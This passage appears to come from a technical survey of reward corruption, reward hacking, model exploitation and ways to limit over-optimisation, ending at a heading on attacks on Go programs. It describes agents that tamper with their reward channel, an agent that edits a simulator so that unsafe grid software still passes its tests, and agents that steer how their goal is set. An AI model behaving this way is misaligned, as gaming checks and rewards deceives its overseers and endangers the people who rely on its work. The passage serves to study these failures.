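Everitt and colleagues study Markov decision processes in which every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only an observed reward. A corruption function determines the observed reward from the state and its true reward. In the boat race, it returns the true reward on most of the course and a high reward in the lagoon, where the true reward is 0. The same model covers broken sensors and agents that take control of the channel that delivers their reward. Everitt and colleagues measure regret in true reward.

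They prove that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The theorem is related to the no-free-lunch theorems for search, but its proof pairs worlds instead of counting functions. Each world has a mirror world, where the true reward of each state is 1 minus the original. The mirror world's corruption function cancels this reversal, so the agent sees the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to t after t steps, so a policy that earns more in one world must earn less in the other.

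In one of the paper's examples, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower, where the sensor reads 1, or bake cakes in the kitchen, where the sensor reads 0. The sensor is right in one world and reversed in another, where baking is worth 1 and showering is worth 0. A robot that spends 700 of 1,000 steps in the shower has a regret of 300 in the first world and 700 in the second. However the robot divides its time, the two regrets add up to 1,000, so one of them is at least 500.

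This resembles the example of the two doors, except that everything here is reversible. The robot can move between the shower and the kitchen any number of times without finding out which world it is in, whereas an agent that went through the wrong door discovered its mistake. As with the doors, choosing between the two worlds by a coin toss defeats every policy on average.

Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. The theorem is useful because it makes designers state what connection they assume.

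### Which assumptions restore learning

Everitt and colleagues make the natural assumption that errors are rare. They suppose that the designers have made some states safe from corruption and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, in which the agent can reach any state and stay in it, and at least half of the states outside the safe set have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

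An agent that maximises observed reward still fails in some worlds that meet these conditions, and so does a Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence. Suppose 100 states have observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and at most two of them are corrupt. After visiting them all, the Bayesian agent settles in the state it expects to be best, say the one with an observed reward of 1. But the same observations fit a world in which that state's true reward is 0.01 and the state with an observed reward of 0.01 is really worth 1. If the agent is in that world, it gets 0.99 less reward per step than it could from then on.

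This is a worst case. If the two corrupt states were picked uniformly at random from the 100, the agent's preferred state would be corrupt only 2% of the time. The theorem therefore matters most where errors tend to produce high readings, as with the short-circuited sensor.

Feedback about other states helps much more. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if a corrupt state exaggerates its own reward, the agent has no other observation to check it against. A robot in the kitchen could instead ask a person whether it should be standing in the shower. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if it can observe each one either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. With two corrupt states, observing a reward from five states is enough, because at least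 three of them show the true reward. The Bayesian agent's average regret then tends to zero.

This result assumes that the error depends on where the agent is, not on which state is being judged. That assumption fits a faulty sensor but not a badly chosen reward. In the boat race, the score for the lagoon was too high, and it would have been just as high if the agent had checked it from elsewhere on the course. Everitt and colleagues accept that mistakes in a supervisor's judgement probably call for different assumptions.

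An agent without richer feedback can reduce the damage by accepting a high reward instead of seeking the highest. A quantilising agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward above some threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 states, at most one is corrupt, and high rewards are as common as assumed above. The best threshold is then about 0.97, which leaves at least 32 states to choose from. The agent has about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt state, and its average regret is at most about 0.06 per step. Adding random actions doesn't give the same protection, because most actions may lead to the corrupt state.

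### When raising one reward lowers another

A designer usually has a particular proxy in mind, so it is useful to know whether improving that proxy could ever make things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the value of policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are a hackable pair, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

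J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of reward functions is hackable if changing from some policy to another raises one reward and lowers the other. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

In one simple example, an environment has a single state and three actions. Their true rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0, and their proxy rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The proxy is almost correct, and its only error is giving the first two actions the same reward.

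| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 1 | 1 |
| Always the second action | 1 | 0.9 |
| Always the third action | 0 | 0 |
| 90% first, 10% third | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 95% second, 5% third | 0.95 | 0.855 |

The two rewards never rank the three policies that each always take a single action in opposite orders, although the first two have the same proxy reward. Randomised policies can be ranked in opposite orders. Moving from the fourth policy in the table to the fifth raises the proxy reward from 0.90 to 0.95 but lowers the true reward from 0.90 to 0.855. The fifth policy takes the worthless action less often, which raises both rewards, but it also replaces the best action with the second best, which lowers only the true reward.

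The first theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that this is unavoidable. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, roughly a region where one can adjust every action probability slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Then two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. A proxy that ignores some detail of the true reward is therefore always hackable on such a set, unless the proxy is trivial.

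The proof is short if policies may depend on the whole history. If a pair of non-trivial rewards is unhackable, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. A biased coin tossed at the start can mix the two, so that the agent follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture's value rises steadily from worst to best under each reward.

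Any other policy has the same true value as one of these mixtures and the same proxy value as one of them. If these are different mixtures, the one halfway between them has a higher value than the policy under one reward and a lower value under the other, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. Each policy must therefore match a single mixture under both rewards, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

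In the example, the second action earns a true reward of 0.9, the same as a mixture with λ = 0.9, and a proxy reward of 1, the same as a mixture with λ = 1. The mixture with λ = 0.95 earns 0.95 on both, so switching from it to the second action raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues need a more geometric argument for policies that depend only on the current state. It uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. They also show that considering only policies whose proxy reward is close to the highest possible doesn't help, because this set still contains an open set. In the example, taking the first action 99% of the time and the third 1% earns 0.99 on both rewards. Taking the second action 99.5% of the time and the third 0.5% raises the proxy reward to 0.995 and lowers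 the true reward to about 0.896. Nearly deterministic policies have the same problem, as do policies close to a base policy that gives every action some probability.

### Finite sets of policies

The second theorem is more encouraging. Its original statement is that for any finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, every reward function can be paired with a non-trivial one so that the pair is unhackable but not equivalent. The proof gradually changes the reward into its opposite and stops at the first tie, since two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking. In the one-state example, raising the reward of the second action from 0.9 to 1 makes the first two deterministic policies tie, which gives the proxy in the table.

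*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, corrects this theorem. If there are only two policies, a second reward function can only rank them the same way, rank them the opposite way, or make them tie, so it is equivalent, hackable or trivial, respectively. The same problem arises whenever the frequencies with which the policies take each action in each state all lie on a single line. The theorem holds once this case is excluded. The researchers consider the omission minor, and it doesn't affect the three deterministic policies in the example.

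Even for finite sets, it can be hard to tell which simplifications are safe. Skalse and colleagues consider a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, where each clean room is worth 1. Leaving the kitchen out of the reward is safe. But if the reward covers only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, which would be worth twice as much. Rewarding all rooms equally is safe if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if they are 1, 1.5 and 3, because the last room is then worth more than the other two together.

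The safe cases also depend on the robot choosing its actions without randomness. If the proxy reward leaves out the kitchen, a robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Switching to cleaning only the attic, with probability one half, raises the proxy reward to 0.5 on average but lowers the true reward to the same value. Many reinforcement learners choose their actions partly at random, so the first theorem usually applies to them.

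### How much hackability matters

Being hackable is a weak property. It requires only one pair of policies that the two rewards rank differently, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to move from one policy to the other. The two rewards in the one-state example are hackable, but a learner that fully maximises the proxy reward takes some mixture of the first two actions. Its true reward is therefore at least 0.9, so it loses at most a tenth of the attainable reward. In the boat race, by contrast, optimisation led to a policy that never finished the race.

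The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a high true reward and a low proxy reward, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, and that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so can't be safely optimised. The first claim follows from their theorem, but the second depends on how large the reversals are and whether training reaches them, which the theorem doesn't address.

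### Errors in a model of the world

An agent with the right reward can still act badly if it is wrong about how the world works. Many systems plan with a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the chosen action. A policy that succeeds in the model may fail in reality, as when a robot controller exploits a flaw in the simulator it was trained in. Researchers call this model exploitation.

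*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines an exploitable pair in the same way as a hackable pair, but with one reward function and two sets of transition probabilities. A model and reality form an exploitable pair if some change of policy raises the value predicted by the model but lowers the real value. The paper proves that, on any set of policies containing an open set, a model and reality always form an exploitable pair unless the ranking of policies is the same under both or all policies have the same value under one of them.

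The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards but depends on the transition probabilities in a more complicated way. The new proof uses small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If some small change raises one value and lowers the other, the pair is exploitable. If no such change exists anywhere in the open set, the two values always increase in the same direction there. Each value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so this agreement extends to all policies, and the two values rank them the same way. The argument doesn't depend on why the two values differ, so it also gives a new proof of the first theorem of Skalse and colleagues.

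The theorem about finite sets has no counterpart here. The counterexample has two states and three policies, one of which earns the full reward at every step, one nothing, and one something in between. This is less worrying than it may seem, because every possible model ranks the three policies correctly. No two models rank them differently, so there can be no unexploitable pair with different rankings.

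They also derive a practical guarantee by ignoring small reversals. Let ε be the largest reversal that the designers will tolerate, and let δ be the model's error. This error is the largest difference, for any state and action, between the probabilities that the model and reality give to the same set of next states. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of γ, the agent's effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. No change of policy can raise one value and lower the other by more than ε each if this horizon is at most

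H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With a model error of 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps if the designers tolerate a reversal of 1, the most that a single step can earn. Cutting the error to 0.0025 extends the horizon only to 21 steps. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps, which requires an error of about 0.0001.

The paper uses a small example to show that any longer horizon can be unsafe. An agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. One action keeps it there, and the other has a 1% chance each time of dropping it into a trap where the reward is always 0. The agent's model swaps the two actions. With a horizon of 11 steps, an agent that trusts the model expects a total reward of 11 and gets 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, it expects 100 and gets about 50, although no probability in the model is off by more than 0.01. Most models have less systematic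 errors, so they may be safe over longer horizons.

### Learning the goal from a teacher

If designers can't write down the true reward, the agent could try to learn it from people, but this can go wrong if the agent pursues the reward while still learning it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother, learning nothing from her answer and simply choosing the easier goal.

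Stopping the agent from changing the odds of each goal isn't enough. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent may reverse the goal, so that it wants the other colour to win. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, but the agent prefers to reverse the goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues argue that the goal should depend only on facts about the environment that the agent can't influence.

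A student that only watches its teacher can't manipulate the teacher, but it may still fail to learn. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers someone's reward function from their behaviour. In *IRL is hard*, Kosoy constructs an environment where no efficient student can infer the teacher's reward function, even though it depends on a single unknown bit and an efficient program can compute everything in the environment. The proof assumes that public-key cryptography is possible, where anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a private key can efficiently decrypt it.

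A simpler game illustrates the idea. In each round, the environment publishes a key, and the player encrypts a 0 or a 1 followed by 200 random digits with it and sends the result. The environment decrypts the message and gives a reward if the first digit matches a hidden bit. The teacher knows the bit and wins every round. The student sees only the encrypted messages, which look random whatever the bit is, so when it takes over it can only guess. It could play perfectly if someone told it the bit.

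This game has a loophole, because the teacher could use zeros instead of random digits, and the student could then encrypt both possible messages and see which one matches. Kosoy's construction closes the loophole with two pairs of keys and an Adversary that gains whenever the teacher loses. The Adversary can exploit any predictable choice, so the teacher's best efficient strategy is essentially unique, and it makes the messages look random. After watching any feasible number of rounds, an efficient student does no significantly better than one that ignored the teacher.

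The encrypted messages contain the answer, and a student with unlimited computing time could break the encryption and read it. This differs from the mirror worlds, where the observations contain no evidence about which world is real.

Two changes to the setting could let the student learn. The teacher could give up some reward to signal the bit, but Kosoy doubts this would work for human goals, because people can't state their preferences precisely enough to transmit them. The student could also take turns with the teacher. This doesn't help if the environment's responses can depend on who is acting, because the student may then get no information while in control. If the responses can't depend on who is acting, Kosoy expects that the student could try each possible goal, compare the results with the teacher's, and learn which goal is right.

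Kosoy developed a related idea in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the agent can hand any decision to an advisor who knows the reward. If the agent's hypotheses include the truth, it obtains nearly all the attainable value as its planning horizon grows. The theorem allows for corrupt states, in which someone has manipulated or replaced the advisor. But the advisor must avoid these states as if they led to the worst possible outcome, and must be nearly rational the rest of the time. A follow-up, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, calls near-rationality a "rather strong assumption", because the advisor has to be more likely to choose the best action than any other.

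### Are the bad cases typical?

Commenters on *IRL is hard* questioned what such a construction shows about learning in practice. One said that an environment hostile to the learner can obviously hurt it. Kosoy replied that this isn't obvious in advance, because bandit algorithms such as Exp3 can cope with hostile environments by randomising.

The main objection was that worst cases may be very unusual. Learning complicated human preferences doesn't seem much like breaking a code, and a commenter argued that computational hardness blocks people in practice only when somebody has designed a problem to be hard. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is intractable in the worst case, but people can usually find a good enough route. Another comment extended the point to no-free-lunch theorems in general, arguing that they cause trouble only if the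 environment behaves like a clever enemy of the particular agent.

Kosoy disagreed that hardness is so rare. A machine that could quickly solve every instance of the standard hard problems would largely automate engineering design and mathematical proof, so their difficulty must be holding people back now. Kosoy also cited a result by Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin that, if cryptography is possible at all, some hard problems remain hard on average for instances drawn almost uniformly at random.

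Kosoy added that the first counterexample found is usually the most contrived, because it is the easiest to prove, so less contrived ones may exist. Where safety is at stake, Kosoy argued, the burden of proof should fall on whoever claims that the bad environments are exceptional. That person should be able to define a natural class of environments that excludes the bad ones but still allows other agents as complex as the learner. Kosoy guessed that in a typical environment a student could extract some, but not all, of the important information about the goal.

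Kosoy is right that anyone who guarantees a student will learn its teacher's goal bears the burden of proof. They have to state which environments the guarantee covers, and the counterexample shows that it can't cover all efficiently computable ones. But where the burden of proof lies isn't evidence about how often learning fails, and Kosoy presented the guess about typical environments as an intuition.

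The objection is also weaker for proxy rewards than for a student watching a teacher. An optimiser doesn't sample plans at random, so the share of plans that the proxy scores wrongly is a poor guide to the result. In the example with 1,000 plans, only 1% of the scores were wrong, but the optimiser chose a worthless plan every time. If the five worthless plans had scored 0.5 instead of 1, it would have chosen a correctly scored plan. The outcome depends on how often errors put a bad plan at the top of the ranking, and none of these theorems gives that frequency for rewards people actually design.

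## How much a designer must specify in a complex environment

Amodei and colleagues predicted in 2016 that more complex agents and environments would bring more reward hacking, much as longer programs have more bugs. An agent with more strategies available has more chances to find a flaw in its reward. A learned reward with very detailed inputs is also vulnerable, because an agent can exploit a reward that is far too high along a single dimension. In the simple systems of the time, designers could often correct such failures with little harm. For example, a company whose program kept enlarging its most popular advertisements could replace the program and lose only some revenue.

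This was only an analogy. Skalse and colleagues later proved that nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable, but their theorem holds even in an environment with one state, so it doesn't link hacking to complexity. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes that link by proving a lower bound on how much information about the designers' preferences a safe reward must contain. The bound grows as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about.

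### Ignorant policies and ignorant goals

In Marklund and colleagues' model, an outcome is everything that follows from the agent's choice of policy, such as all the future logs of a computer system. The true reward gives each outcome a score between −1 and 1, regardless of how the agent brought it about. They call such a reward consequentialist. This kind of reward is appealing because designers can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, whereas a system that only imitates people can't go beyond what they do.

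The designers choose a proxy reward before anyone knows the environment. The agent then learns the environment completely and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best expected true reward from fully optimising a goal chosen without that information. If the goal came from an untrained network that scores camera images, a superintelligent robot would rearrange the world to produce whatever images scored highest, and the world might become unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues assume that most outcomes are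 worth about 0, so the primordial value is close to 0 and the contemporary value is much higher.

They call performance catastrophic if the expected true reward is below a safety threshold, which can be anywhere from just above the primordial value up to the contemporary value. This definition is milder than it sounds, since with a threshold of 0.5, an average of 0.45 counts as catastrophic.

The main example is an agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. It is rewarded for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It also edits the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. The outage count falls, but the risk of a large blackout rises. An agent that made random changes would struggle to get even one accepted. This agent does harm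 because it knows its environment well, whereas the learner in the earlier theorems fails for lack of that knowledge.

### The lower bound

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy can bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, V the safety threshold, and b the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward at that baseline. The first theorem states that if the agent's expected true reward is at least V, the proxy must contain at least

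(1/p) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the true reward. The expression in square brackets is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Suppose one outcome in 2,700 is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, which makes b about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the divergence is about 2.33 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.33 million bits.

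The agent in effect goes down the proxy's ranking of outcomes and takes the first one it can bring about. Each outcome is so rarely attainable that the agent hardly ever gets the top one, and roughly the first million matter. Those million must have an average true reward of at least 0.5, while a million outcomes picked blindly would average no more than 0.01. Raising the average that much takes at least 2.33 bits of information per outcome. Marklund and colleagues compare the ranking to a contingency plan, which has to list many safe outcomes because the designers don't know which ones the agent will be able to reach.

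The bound depends far more on how hard outcomes are to attain than on how rare good outcomes are. Cutting b to a thousandth of its value raises the divergence only from 2.33 to 7.3 bits, but making every outcome a thousand times harder to attain multiplies the bound by a thousand. If the designer specifies too little, the limit on expected true reward falls gradually. With a million bits instead of 2.33 million, the expected true reward can be at most about 0.28.

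The theorem concerns an average over randomly drawn environments and true rewards, like the coin toss between heaven and hell. It doesn't require an adversary, so in this respect it is stronger than a diagonal construction.

The 2.33 million bits would fit in a file of under 300 kilobytes. But designers who conveyed their preferences only by answering yes-or-no questions would have to give more than two million answers, because each carries at most one bit. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be much larger. They estimate that describing one outcome of the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

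### What the bound assumes

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict any other. This assumption can make the bound far too high. Suppose every outcome includes a record of 20 fair coin tosses that the agent can't influence. No policy can then produce any exact outcome with probability above one in a million, so the bound exceeds 2.4 million bits even if the environment is otherwise simple. But designers who don't care about the tosses wouldn't have to specify anything extra.

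The second theorem allows for this by sorting outcomes into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, and different groups have independent rewards. The formula is the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable group. If each group contains every possible result of the coin tosses, p can reach 1, and the bound falls to 2.33 bits.

Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalisation helps this much in practice, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. In the extreme case, where the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none, the group is no more likely to be attainable than any single member. But if a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the bound is only 3.7 bits. Real cases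 presumably lie in between. They leave other forms of generalisation to future work, so the theorems don't show whether a realistic bound is closer to a few bits or to millions.

The model also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable, which matters for the estimate in terabytes. Good records are a minute fraction of all possible records because nearly every possible terabyte of data is noise that no energy grid could produce. But an agent that knows its environment can rule out the noise itself, so the designers only need to distinguish good records from bad ones among those that could occur. The designers also know a good deal about power grids before they write the reward, whereas in the model their proxy reflects only their preferences.

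The agent must also know its environment fully and find the best of all possible policies. The diagonal constructions prove that no computable learner can do this in every computable environment, so the theorem describes a limit that real systems may approach in some environments and not in others. Marklund and colleagues also note that companies usually fix a system's parameters before deploying it. Such a system is no longer explicitly maximising a reward, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when it would behave as if it were.

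### A small amount of pressure

The bound doesn't apply to an agent that optimises only weakly. In the third theorem, the agent starts from a default, an even mixture of the best policies one could choose without information. It maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence between its new mixture of policies and the default. The agent stays close to the default when λ is small, and the proxy reward dominates its choice of policies when λ is large.

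Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designers can supply, some proxy and some value of λ bring the expected true reward above the contemporary value. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, requires only that the default policies sometimes differ in true value.

The gain may be tiny. The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. If the multiple is 0.1 and there are two default policies, worth 0.4 and 0.6 in an unknown order, the expected true reward initially rises by only 0.001 per unit of λ. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a given proxy will help, or specify which λ designers should use. Several other papers address these questions.

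### Staying close to a base policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) say that designers choose a proxy by picturing ordinary behaviour and looking for a measure that tracks their goal there. In a traffic simulation with a few autonomous cars among human drivers, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. But when the researchers trained the autonomous cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved faster while drivers on the ramps stood still.

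Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions that arise under a base policy, such as typical human driving. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

Their theorem limits the damage. Let x be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, with all gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The gain in true reward is then at least

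(1/r) × [x − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's behaviour differs from the base policy's. For each action in each state, we divide how often the new policy takes it by how often the base policy does. χ² is the average of these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy scores half of the base policy's behaviour one standard deviation above the mean and the other half one standard deviation below it. A policy that keeps only the higher-scoring half has x = 1 and χ² = 1, so its true reward rises by at least 0.5. If another policy has the same x but a χ² of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so that policy may be worse than the base policy. If a policy does anything that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee.

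The method lets a designer specify less because the base policy supplies information that the reward lacks. However, the guarantee covers only behaviour the base policy already shows occasionally, so it wouldn't cover a cure for cancer that depends on steps nobody has ever taken. Staying with the base policy also satisfies the theorem, so the theorem can rule out hacking without guaranteeing any improvement.

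Developers of language models commonly use a KL penalty on changes to the probabilities of individual actions. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, this has the same effect as penalizing changes in how often the policy reaches each situation. Over many steps, the two penalties can differ greatly. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time kept its actions close to the base policy's but drove the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to guarantee a minimum true reward.

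They tested both kinds of penalty in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the values for traffic and glucose in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
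| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Unrestricted training on the proxy did much worse than the base policy in every setting. The χ² penalty avoided this and achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. These figures overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which designers couldn't measure.

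Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They show that the gain in true reward is then at least

r x − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − x²).

In the example with x = 1 and χ² = 1, this gives 0.8 instead of 0.5. However, both formulas are positive for the same policies, those with x² greater than (1 − r²)χ². The new formula therefore certifies the same policies as better than the base policy, but it measures their guaranteed gain more accurately, which helps the agent choose among them.

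In experiments by Liu and colleagues, their policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. They also drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic simulations, and their policies generally had a higher average reward and less variation. Part of the improvement came from more thorough training of the network that estimates departures from the base policy. The older method trained this network too little, so its policies still visited situations that the base policy never reached. Longer training improved that method too. Designers still have to guess the correlation r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

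### Stopping before the true reward falls

Another way to limit optimisation is to end training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why this can help. It represents a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. Each reward function is a direction, and a policy's value under that reward function rises as its point moves in that direction. The points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides.

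Training starts with a policy inside the shape and moves it in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both rise at first. When the policy reaches a side, it can only move along that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The same can happen at each further side it reaches.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this happens in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. They made proxies by blending the true reward with a second random reward. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. This figure is for randomly generated rewards and includes falls of any size. Each fall is measured from the best policy reached during optimisation, so a final policy can count as a failure and still be better than the base policy.

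The stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward. Training stops once the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the highest possible rate. With a limit of 30 degrees, training stops when the rate falls below half the maximum, and with 60 degrees, when it falls below 87% of the maximum. Until then, no true reward within the limit can have fallen.

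The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. About four in five cases had no fall to prevent, so much of this caution was unnecessary. If the designers set the limit too low, the rule may not prevent a fall.

Users can also over-optimise a proxy without training anything. In best-of-n selection, a language model generates n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. As n grows, the winner is more likely to be an answer that the reward model scores too highly, as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

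Suppose an answer's true reward equals its percentile in the proxy ranking, written as a number from 0 to 1, except that answers in the top 5% have a true reward of 0. If we sample n answers and keep the one the proxy ranks highest, the expected true reward is n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹. This rises from 0.45 with one answer to 0.62 with four, then declines. With 14 or more answers it is lower than with one, and with 50 it is 0.07.

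*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for best-of-n and some similar methods, the expected true reward has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. If that point is a peak, the paper calls it the hacking threshold. The theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows the true reward to keep rising, to fall from the start, or to fall first and then rise.

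A single peak is easy to search for. The HedgeTune algorithm finds it from a sample of answers that have both proxy and true scores. The true scores might come from a slower, better reward model. One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top 5%. A softer form of selection, which sometimes picks an answer other than the highest-scoring one, raised the expected true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. A second experiment trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger one. Where hacking occurred, the right setting avoided it, but where the small model consistently disagreed with the larger one, it was best not to select at all.

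### Repairing the reward

Designers can keep improving the reward instead of limiting the agent. Marklund and colleagues suggest this, since their theorems cover only rewards fixed in advance. They accept that designers can usually patch a flaw once they find it, and argue that the hard part is listing all possible flaws beforehand. Designers who can wait to see what the agent does don't need to plan for every contingency in advance.

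Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate the process:

1. Train a policy on the current proxy.
2. Show a person pairs of runs, one from this policy and one from a reference policy, and ask which is better.
3. Learn a correction from the answers, add it to the original proxy, and repeat.

The correction could raise the score of the better run or lower that of the worse one. The method is biased toward lowering the worse run's score, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high for bad behaviour. If the proxy already ranks a pair of runs correctly, the method is designed to leave their scores unchanged.

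Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people compare every relevant pair of runs and never make mistakes. They also study a variant that explores more widely, and prove that its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This second result doesn't cover the version they tested, which leaves out the wider exploration.

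They tested it on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato simulations, using preferences computed from the true reward. It outperformed the reference policy in all four. Within the number of comparisons allowed, it also matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from scratch, and this held even when the reference policy was an untrained network.

A repaired reward can still fail when the agent trains on it for longer. Longer training did no harm in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but it eventually made the results worse in the glucose simulation. The method also corrects bad behaviour only after designers have seen it. The first mistreatment of a real patient might be irreversible, so designers would need to protect the patient before the first comparison, for example by having the agent ask a mentor before it acts.

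## Experiments with strong agents in adversarial and changed environments

The proofs show that every fixed learner does badly in some environment, but they don't show how hard it is to find such an environment for a system that usually performs well. Researchers can test this by freezing a trained agent, so that it stops learning, and training a second program to make it fail. If the second program succeeds, a search can find an environment where the agent does badly. If it doesn't, the agent may be robust, or the search may have been too weak.

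These experiments can't show that every agent must have such a weakness. The best-known ones use the board game Go, where the opponent is part of the environment. Go is a finite game, and its scoring usually includes a half-point to prevent draws, so there is a perfect strategy that would win with one of the two colours against any opponent. Nobody can compute that strategy, so in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) assumed that existing programs have weaknesses and tested whether an attacker could find one efficiently.

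### Beating KataGo

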